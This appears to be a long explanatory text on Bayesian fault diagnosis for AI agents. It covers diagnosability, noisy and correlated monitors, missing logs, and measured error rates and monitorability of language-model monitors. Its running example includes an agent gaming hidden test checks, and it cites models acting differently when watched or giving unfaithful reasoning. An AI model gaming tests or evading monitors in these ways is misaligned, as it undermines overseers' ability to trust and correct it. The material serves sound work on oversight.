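*A maturity framework for data driven maintenance* (2024) calls a fault detectable if some symptom indicates it, and isolable if the symptoms also distinguish it from all other faults. R and O are detectable but not isolable, because their rows are identical.

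The syndrome is the full pattern of monitor results at a given time. An ambiguity group is a set of faults that the monitors cannot distinguish, such as R and O. *FDG* (2021) applies the term to program elements that run in exactly the same tests. In its example, three tests divide five elements into two pairs and a single element. Debugging tools that rank elements by how often they run in failing tests give both members of a pair the same score, so the programmer has to inspect both.

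Bayes' rule shows why more data doesn't help. Suppose that R and O each make the hidden checks fail on 70% of runs, that exactly one of them is present, and that the operator starts by thinking R three times as likely as O. After a thousand runs, the operator is quite sure that something is wrong, but the odds of R over O are still 3 to 1, because every result, pass or fail, has a likelihood ratio of 1.

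If the failure rates differed, say 70% under R and 60% under O, repeated runs would slowly distinguish the two faults. Shifting the odds by a factor of 100 would take roughly 200 independent runs. The operator would also need to know both rates accurately, since an error of ten percentage points in one could erase the difference, and nobody has figures that accurate for most faults in AI agents.

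*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about testing a model's aims. If two hypotheses about those aims predict the same behaviour throughout an evaluation and different behaviour outside it, no amount of evaluation data can tell them apart. With a sensor, this limit comes from the instruments, but when a model adapts to being evaluated, its own behaviour helps determine what the evaluators can observe.

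### Faults in combination

Different rows are enough to separate single faults if the links are reliable, but may not be enough when several faults are present at once. According to the *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017), engineers can sometimes recognise simultaneous faults by merging their signatures, putting a 1 wherever any of the faults has one. This works only if the merged signature differs from that of every single fault. Merging the rows for T and G gives three 1s, the same as the row for S, so a broken tool interface together with gaming looks just like lost task state.

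S can also hide other faults. If every link worked every time, five of the eight combinations of T, S and G would set off all three monitors: S alone, S with either or both of the others, and T with G.

*Network Capability in Localizing Node Failures via End-to-end Path Measurements* (2015) addresses this problem in computer networks, using a condition from group testing, the study of how to find a few abnormal items by testing them in batches. Applied to the table, the condition is that the combined rows of any k faults never cover the whole row of another fault. Each absent fault then has at least one symptom that none of the k active faults can cause, so the absence of that symptom rules the fault out. The coding agent's table fails the condition even for k = 1, because the row for S covers every other row. A monitor that compares the tool's interface version with the one the agent expects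 would help, since only T would set it off.

### Two failed tests, five explanations

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) gives a small example from self-driving cars. One program lists the obstacles it detects with lidar, which measures distances using laser pulses, and another lists those it detects with a camera. A fusion program combines the two lists into a third. One test compares the lidar list with the camera list, and another compares the camera list with the fused list. Ideally, each test fails whenever at least one of its two lists is wrong.

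To keep the example simple, a list is wrong exactly when the program that produced it has failed, and the fusion program can produce a correct list from a faulty input. There are eight possible sets of wrong lists:

| Wrong lists | Lidar against camera | Camera against fused |
|---|---|---|
| None | pass | pass |
| Lidar | fail | pass |
| Fused | pass | fail |
| Camera | fail | fail |
| Lidar and fused | fail | fail |
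| Lidar and camera | fail* | fail |
| Camera and fused | fail | fail* |
| All three | fail* | fail* |

\* An ideal test fails here. A real one may pass if both lists contain the same error.

Suppose both tests fail. Five sets fit, and they have little in common: the camera may be the only culprit, or it may be the only part that works. If at most one list is wrong, however, only the camera fits. The assumption about the number of faults does as much for the diagnosis as the two tests do. (Antonante and colleagues state the limit as two active failure modes, because they count the failed program and its wrong list separately.)

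The other syndromes are easier to interpret if the tests are ideal. If only the lidar–camera test fails, the lidar list must be wrong, because the passing test shows that the camera and fused lists are both correct. The starred entries make this conclusion unreliable. A fusion program can easily copy an error from the camera, such as an obstacle that does not exist. The camera and fused lists then agree with each other but not with the lidar list, and the operator wrongly concludes that the lidar is faulty.

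Antonante and colleagues call a test with this weakness a "Weak-OR" test. It passes when neither output is wrong, fails when exactly one is wrong, and may pass or fail when both are wrong. Their example is two image classifiers that were trained on similar data and may assign the same wrong label. In one of their driving simulations, the camera and lidar both missed a deer, and no test failed while the deer was outside the radar's view. Operators who use one language model to check another run the same risk if both models were trained on similar data.

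### How many faults the tests can always identify

The diagnosability of a system is the largest number of simultaneous faults that an operator can always identify from the syndrome. The sensor example has a diagnosability of one. The four possible cases with at most one wrong list give four different syndromes. If two lists can be wrong, the operator can't always tell which ones are, because a wrong camera list gives the same syndrome as wrong lidar and fused lists together.

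Antonante and colleagues state in a lemma that a system is κ-diagnosable if and only if no two different sets of up to κ faults have a possible syndrome in common. A set can have several possible syndromes because some tests may pass or fail given the same faults. If two sets share a syndrome, an operator who sees it cannot tell which set is present. Otherwise, the operator could in principle look up the syndrome in a list and find the only set that produces it. But checking the condition directly takes a lot of work. With 50 possible faults and up to three present at once, there are 20,876 sets to compare.

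A quicker method comes from research on computers made of many processing units that test one another. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, assumed that a sound unit always tests correctly and that a faulty unit's results can be anything. Their model is now called the PMC model, after their initials.

Suppose five units stand in a ring and each tests the next. If only unit 1 is faulty, unit 5 reports the fault, units 2, 3 and 4 each pass the unit they test, and unit 1's result for unit 2 is unreliable. If unit 2 is also faulty, its result for unit 3 is unreliable too, but may happen to be a pass. All five results can then be the same as before, so although the ring can always identify a single fault, it cannot always identify two.

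Preparata and colleagues proved that identifying up to t simultaneous faults among units that test one another takes at least 2t + 1 units. Suppose two of four units are faulty. The sound pair pass each other and fail the faulty pair, but the faulty pair may also pass each other and fail the sound pair, so the results don't show which pair is sound. A fifth unit would put the sound units in the majority. They also proved that each unit must be tested by at least t others. With fewer testers, all of them could be faulty, and their results wouldn't show whether the unit was faulty too.

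Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, showed that these two conditions are sufficient when no two units test each other, and found the conditions for the general case. Antonante and colleagues apply the general result to Weak-OR tests that each cover exactly two failure modes. With N failure modes in total, the system is κ-diagnosable if:

- κ is at most (N − 1) ÷ 2;
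- at least κ tests cover each failure mode;
- for every whole number q from 0 to κ − 1, every group of N − 2κ + q failure modes shares tests with more than q failure modes outside the group.

The third condition rules out gaps in testing that a count of tests would not reveal. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, give an example with 11 modules that work out a car's position. At least two other modules test each one, so the first two conditions allow two faults. But eight of the modules test only one of the other three, the module that combines all the position estimates. If that module fails along with one of the remaining two, none of the eight can help show which of the two it was. The system is therefore only 1-diagnosable.

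Direct comparisons can handle more faults than the same number of one-way tests. If five outputs form a ring and a Weak-OR test compares each neighbouring pair, the conditions hold for two faults, while the ring of processors can handle only one. This is because a comparison between a correct output and a wrong one always fails, whereas a test run by a faulty processor gives no information.

Tests across time can also raise the number of faults that can be identified. In the 2020 paper, three modules that report 100 times a second are 1-diagnosable at any one instant. Linking three successive instants with consistency checks makes the combined system 3-diagnosable. But a module that is faulty at all three instants counts as three faults, so the gain is mainly for faults that come and go.

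Operators can often manage with a weaker guarantee. Preparata and colleagues define sequential diagnosis, in which the tests only have to locate at least one faulty unit. The operator replaces what they locate and tests again. The ring of five can do this for two faults. With 14 units and up to six faults, their sequential design needs 24 tests, compared with 84 for identifying all the faults at once. *Diagnosis of t/(t+1)-Diagnosable Systems* (Das, Thulasiraman and Agarwal, 1994) studies another compromise, in which the tests narrow up to t faults to a set of at most t + 1 units. The operator may then replace one sound unit. For software this often matters little, since rolling back two components may take little more work than rolling back one.

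### Why noisy tests break the guarantee

These results assume that a test never fails when everything it covers is sound and never misses a single wrong output. Few monitors of AI agents meet that standard. If every test can raise a false alarm or miss a fault, every set of faults can produce every syndrome, so by the lemma the system is not diagnosable for even one fault.

The evidence can still be strong. Suppose that each of the three obstacle lists is wrong 5% of the time, independently, and that a test fails 95% of the time when at least one of its lists is wrong and 2% of the time when neither is. If both tests fail, the probability is 83% that only the camera list is wrong, 13% that two or more lists are wrong, about 3% that only the lidar list or only the fused list is wrong, and 0.7% that no list is wrong. The camera is clearly the first place to look, although the tests have not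 ruled out any of the eight possible sets of wrong lists.

Diagnosability is a worst-case guarantee, and with noisy tests the worst case is always possible. Antonante and colleagues therefore replace this guarantee with a statistical bound on the average number of mistakes in a diagnosis. The conditions for diagnosability still help in designing monitors, because they show which faults the tests could not tell apart even if every test worked as intended.

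### The smallest explanation and the most probable one

When several sets of faults fit the evidence, the operator needs a rule for choosing among them. For tests without random errors, Antonante and colleagues choose the set with the fewest faults. This method always finds the right set if the number of faults is within the system's diagnosability. For noisy tests, they look for the most probable set instead.

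A minimal diagnosis contains no unnecessary parts, but it need not be the smallest set that explains the failures. When both obstacle tests fail, one minimal diagnosis is the camera alone, which is also the smallest. The other is the lidar and fused lists together, because removing either list would leave one failed test unexplained.

If faults are independent, adding a fault to a set multiplies the set's prior probability by the odds of that fault. When all faults are equally likely and each has a probability below one half, a smaller set is therefore more probable than a larger one that explains the evidence equally well. In *Sound, Complete, Linear-Space, Best-First Diagnosis Search*, Rodler (2020) considers the smallest sets appropriate when every component very rarely fails, as in many physical devices, and the most probable sets appropriate when the probabilities are trustworthy, as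 in a software project with a long record of fixed bugs.

The two rules can disagree even with perfect tests. Suppose that in thick fog the lidar list is wrong 30% of the time, the fused list 10% and the camera list only 1%. If both tests fail, the smallest explanation is still a fault in the camera list alone, with a prior probability of 0.01 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.0063. A fault in both the lidar and fused lists, but not the camera list, has a prior probability of 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.99, or about 0.030, nearly five times as high. An operator who chose the smallest set would probably repair a working camera.

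Something similar happens with the coding agent when all three alarms go off. S is the smallest explanation because it is the only single fault that can cause all three. With no recent update, it is also the most probable, at 56%. After an update, T and G together become more probable than S. S alone still has a prior about ten times as high, but the pair is about 15 times as likely to produce all three alarms. The smallest-set rule still chooses S because it uses neither figure.

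Choosing the smallest set can also leave a tie. In one of Rodler's examples, five components have failure probabilities between 5% and 15%, and all four minimal diagnoses contain two components. When only those four are considered, the component probabilities make one diagnosis 37% likely, another 28%, and the other two 17.5% each. This ranking depends on the accuracy of the component probabilities. An operator without reliable figures can reasonably check the smallest set first, but having repaired it is not a good reason to stop looking for other faults.

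### Choosing the next test

When the probabilities of different faults are close, another test is usually the best way to decide between them, and engineers can use Bayes' rule to work out in advance which test is likely to help most. Suppose the hidden checks have failed and the transcript monitor has raised a flag, so the probability of G is 65%. Engineers could rerun the submitted code against the visible tests with different input values. Code written to fit the original values would usually fail. Suppose the code fails this replay test in 90% of cases if G is present and in 20% if it is not.

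The chance of a failed replay is 0.65 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.20, or 65.5%. A failure would raise the probability of G to 0.585 ÷ 0.655, or about 89%, and a pass would lower it to 0.065 ÷ 0.345, or about 19%.

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a fault with probability p, it is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when p is 50% and zero when the answer is certain. At 65% it is 0.93 bits. It would fall to 0.49 bits after a failed replay and 0.70 after a pass, an average of 0.56 when weighted by the chance of each result. The expected information gain is the difference, about 0.37 bits. A perfect test would gain 0.93.

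The most informative test for one fault may be a test for another. Suppose the memory logs show for certain whether the agent lost its task state (S). In the network described earlier, finding that it did would lower the probability of gaming (G) to about 12%, because S would account for both alarms, while ruling out S would raise it to about 93%. The expected information gain about G is 0.51 bits, more than the replay test provides, even though the logs contain no direct evidence of gaming.

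The time each test takes also matters. If reading the logs takes ten minutes and the replay takes an hour, the logs provide about eight times as much information per minute, so engineers should read them first. They should then recalculate the replay's expected gain, which depends on what the logs showed, before deciding whether to run it. Rodler describes the same cycle for logical models, without accounting for time. A program finds a few leading diagnoses, selects the question with the highest expected gain, adds the answer to the model and repeats. In his experiments, each answer eliminated at least one candidate, and the process ended when only one was left. Noisy tests can't eliminate a candidate with certainty, so an operator has to stop when a diagnosis reaches some chosen probability.

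The calculation shows which tests would not help separate the faults in an ambiguity group. Rerunning the hidden checks has an expected gain of zero for distinguishing stale test results (R) from outdated hidden checks (O). Clearing the test runner's stored results and rerunning the visible tests would separate them, because the code is broken under R and should then fail, but is sound under O and would still pass.

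This last test works by changing something instead of waiting for more symptoms, and researchers have started to do the same with AI agents. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes DoVer, a method that changes an intermediate state in an agent's run and checks whether the failure disappears. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) tests whether a recorded trace alone is enough to distinguish the origin of a failure from its later symptoms. If it isn't, intervening may be the only way to find the cause.

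Gathering more information is worthwhile only if it could change what the operator does. Suppose the planned response to gaming takes little effort and is worth carrying out whenever the probability of G is above 15%. The replay test would leave that probability at either 89% or 19%, so the operator would respond either way and doesn't need to run it. If the planned response were instead to withdraw the model, and the operator would do that only above 80%, the test result would determine whether the model is withdrawn.

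## Missing, noisy and duplicated evidence

The calculations so far assumed that each monitor returns a yes or no on every run, and that its result is independent of the other monitors' results given the faults. Real monitoring data seldom meet these assumptions. A transcript monitor often returns a score, logs go missing, two monitors may run on the same language model, and results come in over hours or days. A Bayesian network can handle all of this if the operator adds the right nodes and probabilities, but without them it can give a precise and badly wrong answer.

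### From a score to a likelihood ratio

So far M has stood for a flag from the transcript monitor. Suppose for now that M instead means that the transcript contains suspicious steps, with the same probabilities as before. The monitor reads the transcript and returns a score from 0 to 100. The operator never learns M, only the likelihood ratio of the score between suspicious and clean transcripts.

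Judea Pearl, who introduced Bayesian networks, called such input virtual evidence. The operator adds a node for the score, draws an arrow to it from M, and enters the score as the observation. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) separates a fact from its observation in the same way, because a measuring device may not show the fact exactly as it is. With r as the likelihood ratio of the score, and the hidden checks already failing, the coding-agent model gives

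P(G | H, score) = (0.164 r + 0.102) ÷ (0.252 r + 0.748)

The four numbers are the chances, given H, of gaming with a suspicious transcript, gaming with a clean one, any suspicious transcript and any clean one. The score rates in this table are invented:

| Score | Suspicious transcripts | Clean transcripts | Likelihood ratio | Probability of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 20% | 83% | 0.24 | 18% |
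| 50–79 | 30% | 15% | 2 | 34% |
| 80–100 | 50% | 2% | 25 | 60% |
| 50–100, reported only as a flag | 80% | 17% | 4.7 | 45% |

If the monitor reports only whether the score reached 50, scores of 55 and 95 both give a 45% probability of gaming. The full scores would have given 34% and 60%. An operator needs a threshold for deciding whether to act, but can apply it to the posterior after all the evidence is in.

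Some monitors report a probability, such as a 90% chance of misconduct. This figure already contains a prior, the share of misconduct in the cases used to calibrate the monitor, so it would be wrong to enter it as the posterior. Dividing the reported odds by the odds in the calibration set removes that prior and leaves the likelihood ratio. A reported 90% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9 if half the calibration cases involved misconduct, and 81 if only a tenth did.

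### Gaps in the record

M again stands for the transcript monitor's flag. Suppose the hidden checks have failed and the run left no transcript for the monitor to read. If the gap has nothing to do with the faults, for example because a disk was full, the operator can leave M out. The network then sums over the cases with and without a flag. Their probabilities add up to 1 for every combination of faults, so M has no effect and the probability of gaming stays at 27%. *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (Heckerman, 1996) lists this easy handling of missing entries as an advantage of Bayesian networks. Recording the gap as "no flag" would wrongly lower the probability of gaming to 14%, the value it would have if the monitor had read the transcript and found nothing.

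Sometimes the gap is itself evidence. Suppose transcripts go missing in 30% of runs with gaming and 5% of other runs, perhaps because code that changes the test settings tends to crash the logger. The likelihood ratio is then 6:

posterior odds of G = (0.267 ÷ 0.733) × (0.30 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 2.2

This is a probability of about 69%, slightly higher than the 65% that a flag would have given. An operator who summed out the missing result would report 27%.

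By the same reasoning, a transcript that does exist counts slightly against gaming. Among runs with failed hidden checks and a transcript on file, gaming is present in 21%, so an operator who studied only complete records would underestimate it. A flag on one of these transcripts would raise the probability to 58% rather than 65%. (The later calculations leave out this correction.)

The operator also has to consider which other faults lose transcripts. If lost task state (S) also removes them in 30% of runs, a missing transcript raises the probability of gaming only to 40%, and S becomes the more likely fault at 52%.

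A modeller can include such effects by giving every symptom an observation node whose state is present, absent or unknown. *Recognition Networks for Approximate Inference in BN20 Networks* (2013) adds such a layer to QMR-DT, the medical network with thousands of findings. Doctors check only a few of those findings, and they choose which ones based on the patient's first complaint, what they already suspect, and the cost and risk of each test.

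In *Learning From What You Don't Observe*, Peot (2013) points out that people mention some symptoms before others and look first where they expect to find something. Silence about a prominent symptom is therefore evidence that it was absent. If a user complains that the coding agent forgets instructions and doesn't mention a crash, the agent probably didn't crash. Silence about a subtle symptom, such as an odd choice of tool, is much weaker evidence.

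The numbers needed to model why data go missing are hard to get. *Updating with incomplete observations* (2014) argues that these models take a lot of work to build because they depend on where a system runs, so builders probably can't reuse them. Two companies that deploy the same agent with different logging software could need different numbers.

*Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* uses a medical test to show that a diagnosis can become completely indeterminate if nothing is known about why a value is missing. It proposes a conservative updating rule that avoids unwarranted assumptions about the cause. In the coding-agent example, a cautious operator could try both results that the monitor might have given and report a range from 14% to 65%. That range still assumes that the fault affects whether the result is missing only by changing what the result would have been. When gaming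 itself destroys transcripts, this assumption fails, and the correct figure of 69% lies outside the range.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in September 2026. On long simulated cybersecurity runs, it found up to 80% of the reasoning summaries missing, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). If only the length of a run affects these losses, an operator can add length to the network as an operating condition. Once the operator enters the run's length, missing summaries provide no further information about the faults. If length is left out, a missing summary is evidence of a long run, which may make lost task state more likely.

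### Monitors that share errors

A second transcript monitor adds no evidence if it merely copies the first. Suppose the hidden checks have failed and both monitors have raised a flag. If the second monitor is a copy, the probability of gaming stays at 65%, as it was after the first flag. A network that treats the two as independent, each with the first monitor's rates, would give 85%.

The mistake can also make a system look safer than it is. If neither monitor raises a flag, treating the copy as independent lowers the estimated probability of gaming to 6%, when the correct figure is 14%. Few operators would install an exact copy on purpose, but two monitors built on the same language model, or given nearly the same instructions, may behave almost like copies.

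Adding a common parent node for the two monitors fixes this. The faults point to the new node, "the transcript looks suspicious", which points to both monitors and takes over the probabilities that the first monitor had. If both monitors always report the node's state exactly, the second flag has no effect. Suppose instead that each monitor reports the state correctly 95% of the time and their errors are independent. One flag then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19, for the transcript looking suspicious, and raises the probability of gaming from 27% to 58%. A second flag raises it to 65%. Further monitors of this kind add almost nothing, because they can only confirm that the transcript looks suspicious, and lost task state can also make it look that way.

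Separate leaks cannot replace this node, since a misleading passage in a transcript can cause false alarms in both monitors at once.

An operator can measure how often two monitors make the same errors by testing both on healthy runs and counting the false alarms they have in common. If each has a 3% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, both should flag about 9 of 10,000 healthy runs, compared with about 300 if they are exact copies. Testing both on runs with a known fault shows how many misses they share. A second monitor that reads different evidence, such as the files the agent changed, is likely to share fewer errors with the first than one that reads the same transcript.

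### Evidence that arrives over time

Faults can also come and go. A dynamic Bayesian network models this by repeating the ordinary network at each time step, with an arrow from each fault to the same fault at the next step. The table for that arrow gives the chance that a fault persists and the chance that a new one starts.

Suppose lost task state is the only possible fault, with a 5% chance of being present at the start. It has a 90% chance of lasting into the next run and a 1% chance of starting if it is absent. The hidden checks fail on 41.2% of runs with the fault and 2% without it. The checks then fail, pass and fail again:

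- After the first failure, the probability of the fault is 52%. Allowing for the chance that it clears up or starts anew, it is 47% before the next run.
- The pass lowers it to 35%, which becomes 32% before the third run.
- The second failure raises it to 91%. The same failure considered on its own would have given 52%.

A static model, in which the fault is either present throughout or never present, gives a similar probability of 93%. Suppose the checks then pass 20 times in a row and fail once more. Under the static model, the passes almost rule out the fault, and the new failure raises its probability to only 1%. The dynamic model gives 31% because the fault may have gone away and returned, which makes a long healthy period much weaker evidence against an intermittent fault than it seems.

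Dynamic Bayesian networks become large when a diagnosis depends on how long something lasted or on the order of events. To avoid this, *Beyond Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Kulkarni and Schumann, 2025) joins an ordinary Bayesian network to R2U2, a program that monitors aircraft systems using temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. One such statement is "the battery voltage has been below 21 volts for the last 30 seconds".

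The combined system first turns sensor readings into yes-or-no signals. R2U2 evaluates the timed statements and passes the results to the Bayesian network as symptoms. The network computes the probability of each fault and can send these probabilities back to R2U2 for use in further timed statements. For a statement about the future, such as "the aircraft will reach 300 feet within 20 seconds", R2U2 can output "maybe" until the aircraft reaches that height or the time runs out. The network treats "maybe" as a third state. A coding-agent operator could likewise treat hidden checks that have not finished running as "maybe".

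R2U2 can also ignore an alarm for a set period after the operating mode changes. This would be useful for tool errors that appear while services restart after an update.

Kulkarni and Schumann demonstrated the design on a simulated drone with a battery, a motor and a speed controller. In one scenario, the voltage signal dropped out for up to 30 seconds at a time, and the timed statement stopped these dropouts from counting as a flat battery. In another, either a worn bearing or a damaged winding raised the motor current and later overheated the motor. By then, the Bayesian network on its own gave both faults a high probability. R2U2 distinguished them by checking which fault's probability had risen first.

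Kulkarni and Schumann show that the idea can work, but they present only a few simulated traces and no accuracy statistics, so their results don't show how often it works. Their text and formula also give different durations for the bearing test. They say that filtering a longer period of low voltage takes a buffer of 90 integers, while a dynamic network would need 90 copies of the basic network. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since a dynamic network needs only its latest probabilities when the next state depends on the current one alone, as in the coding-agent example. It needs extra copies or states when it has to track durations. The design also discards information by turning voltages and probabilities into yes-or-no signals, just as a threshold on a monitor's score does.

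*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) also uses a dynamic network, to model an unmanned aircraft that steers along a runway using a neural network's estimates of its position. The dynamic network estimates the probability that the aircraft is within two metres of the centreline. One of its nodes represents a detector for camera images unlike the training data. When the detector raises an alarm, the image counts as weaker evidence of the aircraft's position.

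In a flight simulator, a neural network trained on clear-sky images from the morning and afternoon failed badly under an overcast sky at 12:15 p.m. Its own estimates revealed only 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was too far from the centreline. The dynamic network identified 99% of them, but it also raised an alarm in 20% of the safe cases. When a neural network trained on afternoon images was tested in the morning, its own estimates revealed between 85% and 95% of such cases. The same design can therefore have very different error rates after different training or in different weather.

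### Measured error rates of language-model monitors

In the coding-agent example, the transcript monitor flags 61% of runs whose only fault is gaming and 3% of healthy runs, a likelihood ratio of about 20. Measurements suggest this ratio may be too high.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 samples from question answering, coding and reasoning. The samples are paired, with one response showing misbehavior and one acceptable response to the same request. The misbehavior covers safety and permission violations, answers swayed by a misleading cue, and specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in the task or its scoring. Two experts had to agree on the labels for specification gaming.

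Monitors missed between less than 10% and about 70% of misbehaviour. Those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). On the line Yang and colleagues fitted to the results, a monitor that misses 10% of misbehaviour flags about 45% of acceptable responses, and one that misses half flags about 28%. In both cases, an alarm only about doubles the odds of misbehaviour. In the coding-agent example, doubling the odds would raise the probability of gaming from 27% to about 42%, instead of 65%.

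The best monitors did better than this line. The acceptable responses were probably harder to judge than ordinary traffic, because each answered a request that had also led to misbehaviour. Most of the monitors were also models chosen to cost less than $10 per million output tokens, and newer ones may do better. Yang and colleagues recorded only yes-or-no verdicts, so their results cannot be used to calculate likelihood ratios for individual scores.

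They also fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on up to 153,581 examples. The table shows how four versions did on specification gaming in code, which was not in the training data. The likelihood ratios follow from the two measured rates:

| Training | Gaming caught | Acceptable code flagged | Likelihood ratio of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 51% | 35% | 1.5 |
| Insecure code | 14% | 6% | 2.3 |
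| Question answers swayed by cues | 93% | 89% | 1.04 |
| All the training data | 30% | 7% | 4.3 |

The version that catches 93% of gaming is almost useless for diagnosis because it flags nearly everything. The version trained on all the data is better for diagnosis than the original. Its alarms are stronger evidence of gaming, and a run without an alarm lowers the odds of gaming by a quarter, as it does with the original. Yang and colleagues count this version as a failure to generalise because it misses 70% of gaming, compared with 49% for the original, which is a fair judgement of a monitor meant to stop every case.

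*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict unethical actions before an agent takes them, and adjusts the results to a realistic rate of 8% unethical cases. Even the models whose alarms were more precise than chance missed more than 25% of unethical cases. At an 8% base rate, a monitor with a likelihood ratio of 2 would be right in only about 15% of its alarms.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that claim to have finished a task when the state of their environment shows they have not. It covers 9,876 runs on one benchmark and 1,879 on another. Language-model judges were poor at spotting these false claims, and simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many for the same amount of human review. The classifiers' AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen run with a false claim scores higher than a randomly chosen run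 without one, was 0.83 on the first benchmark and 0.95 on the second. An operator with labelled runs could therefore get better evidence from a simple classifier than from a language-model judge, although the study recommends checking the environment directly when the stakes are high.

An alarm may correctly identify a harmful request, but it is poor evidence of a fault in the agent if the agent then refuses. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested monitors on simulated runs in which the agent was about to refuse a harmful request, and the monitors still flagged a large share of the users. An operator who wants to diagnose the agent should therefore measure false alarms on these runs too.

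### When the monitored model changes

A monitor's error rates depend on both the monitor and the model it watches, so replacing the model can make the rates out of date even if the monitor stays the same. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra was released, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This means that a monitor is less able to infer facts about Astra's behaviour from what it can see, especially Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes before answering).

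OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to monitor both Astra and Sol, and varied what the monitor could read. In tests that didn't prompt the models to avoid detection, the monitor generally did worse on Astra than on Sol when it read the reasoning, either alone or with the actions. It did better on Astra when it read only the actions and final answers.

Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed and was sometimes empty. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned for longer. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra mentioned the opinion in its final answers more often than Sol did, which helped the monitor that received only actions and answers. An operator switching from Sol to Astra would therefore have to lower the link strengths of some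 monitors and raise those of others.

False-alarm rates can also change if the monitored model reasons differently. In a set of impossible coding tasks, Sol's reasoning sometimes described temporary hacks that Sol later removed, and the monitor flagged these runs even though they were acceptable.

In the coding-agent example, suppose a new model halves the link strength from gaming to the transcript monitor, from 0.6 to 0.3, and nothing else changes. After a failed hidden check, the probability of gaming should be 50% if the monitor raises a flag and 22% if it doesn't. The old table, which still uses 0.6, gives 65% and 14%, so the absence of a flag looks more reassuring than it should.

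Correcting the network's table requires a monitor's catch rate and false-alarm rate separately, but OpenAI's main measure, g-mean², combines them. It multiplies the share of bad runs that a monitor catches by the share of good runs that it clears. *Monitoring Monitorability* explains that a random monitor scores 0.25. A monitor that catches 80% of bad runs and clears 90% of good runs scores 0.72, and so does one that catches 90% and clears 80%. However, an alarm from the first has a likelihood ratio of 8, while an alarm from the second has a ratio of 4.5. A fall in the score shows the operator that the rates have changed, but the operator can't work out the new rates from the score alone.

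Estimating link strengths also requires enough test cases. OpenAI reports results for some of these tests with as few as three positive cases, which is far too few. Even with 50 gaming runs, a measured catch rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The runs must also resemble ordinary use, which is hard to ensure for systems that may act differently when watched.

Operators have reason to measure monitorability again after changing how much a model reasons, as well as after a new release. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitorability generally improves as models reason for longer. Lowering the amount of reasoning per task, as Anthropic did with Claude Code in March 2026, could therefore weaken a monitor even if the model stays the same. OpenAI has promised to publish monitorability results for its future frontier reasoning models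 and has added such results to the records of several older models. Operators can use these results to decide when to repeat their own measurements, which have to cover their own monitors, tasks and settings.

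## Where the fault list and the probabilities come from

The numbers in the coding-agent example are all invented. A real network needs a list of faults, arrows to the symptoms they can cause, a prior for each fault, a link strength for each arrow and a leak for each symptom. Engineers draw on four main sources, and none of them supplies everything:

| Source | Fault list and arrows | Priors | Link strengths and leaks |
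|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | Yes | Rough estimates | Rough estimates |
| Fault trees | Yes, for failures the designers foresaw | Only where failure rates are known | Every link is certain unless someone changes it |
| Incident records | Faults that people reported | Relative frequencies only | Some link frequencies, no leaks |
| Injected faults | No | No | Yes, for the faults injected |

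### Asking experts

Manufacturers often start from a failure mode and effects analysis, in which designers record what could fail in a system and how to respond. *Guided root cause analysis of machine failures* (van Gerwen, 2023) describes how a project on Canon's industrial printers turns such knowledge into a Bayesian network. A printer has thousands of replaceable parts, too many to draw the network by hand, so the project describes each type of part once, including how it normally behaves and how it can fail. A program then assembles these descriptions into a network. An AI operator could likewise describe a test runner once and reuse the description for every agent that depends on it.

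The probabilities are harder to get. As van Gerwen notes, people generally find it easier to estimate how often a cause produces an effect than how often the effect is due to that cause. An engineer can make a fair guess at how many of 100 runs with lost task state would fail the hidden checks. It is harder for the same engineer to estimate how often lost task state is the reason for a failed check, because that also depends on how common every other fault is.

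Some experts will not give numbers. Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (*How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, 2013) had bad experiences with existing methods while building a model for cancer treatment, and designed a scale marked with both words and numbers. Experts could use it to give many probabilities quickly, though that doesn't show the estimates were accurate.

*Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks* (Druzdzel, 2013) describes a method for turning whatever an expert is willing to state into equations and inequalities. Suppose an engineer will say only that gaming (G) is rarer than lost task state (S), and that S affects at most 10% of runs. If all pairs of values that fit these statements are equally plausible, the average is 3.3% for G and 6.7% for S. The method also keeps the spread around those averages, so later users can see how vague the engineer's statements were.

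### Converting a fault tree

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works down through AND and OR gates to the basic events that could cause it. For example, stale test results (R), one of the explanations for the failing hidden checks, occur if the test runner keeps old results and its freshness check fails. The freshness check fails if a version label is missing or the server's clock is wrong.

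*Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* gives the rules for conversion. *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* (2013) turns each basic event into a node without parents and each gate into a node whose table contains only zeros and ones. An event that appears several times in the tree becomes a single node. With invented priors, the fragment is:

| Node | Parents | Probability |
|---|---|---|
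| Old results kept | None | 0.10 |
| Version label missing | None | 0.05 |
| Server clock wrong | None | 0.02 |
| Freshness check fails | Label, clock | 1 if either is true, otherwise 0 |
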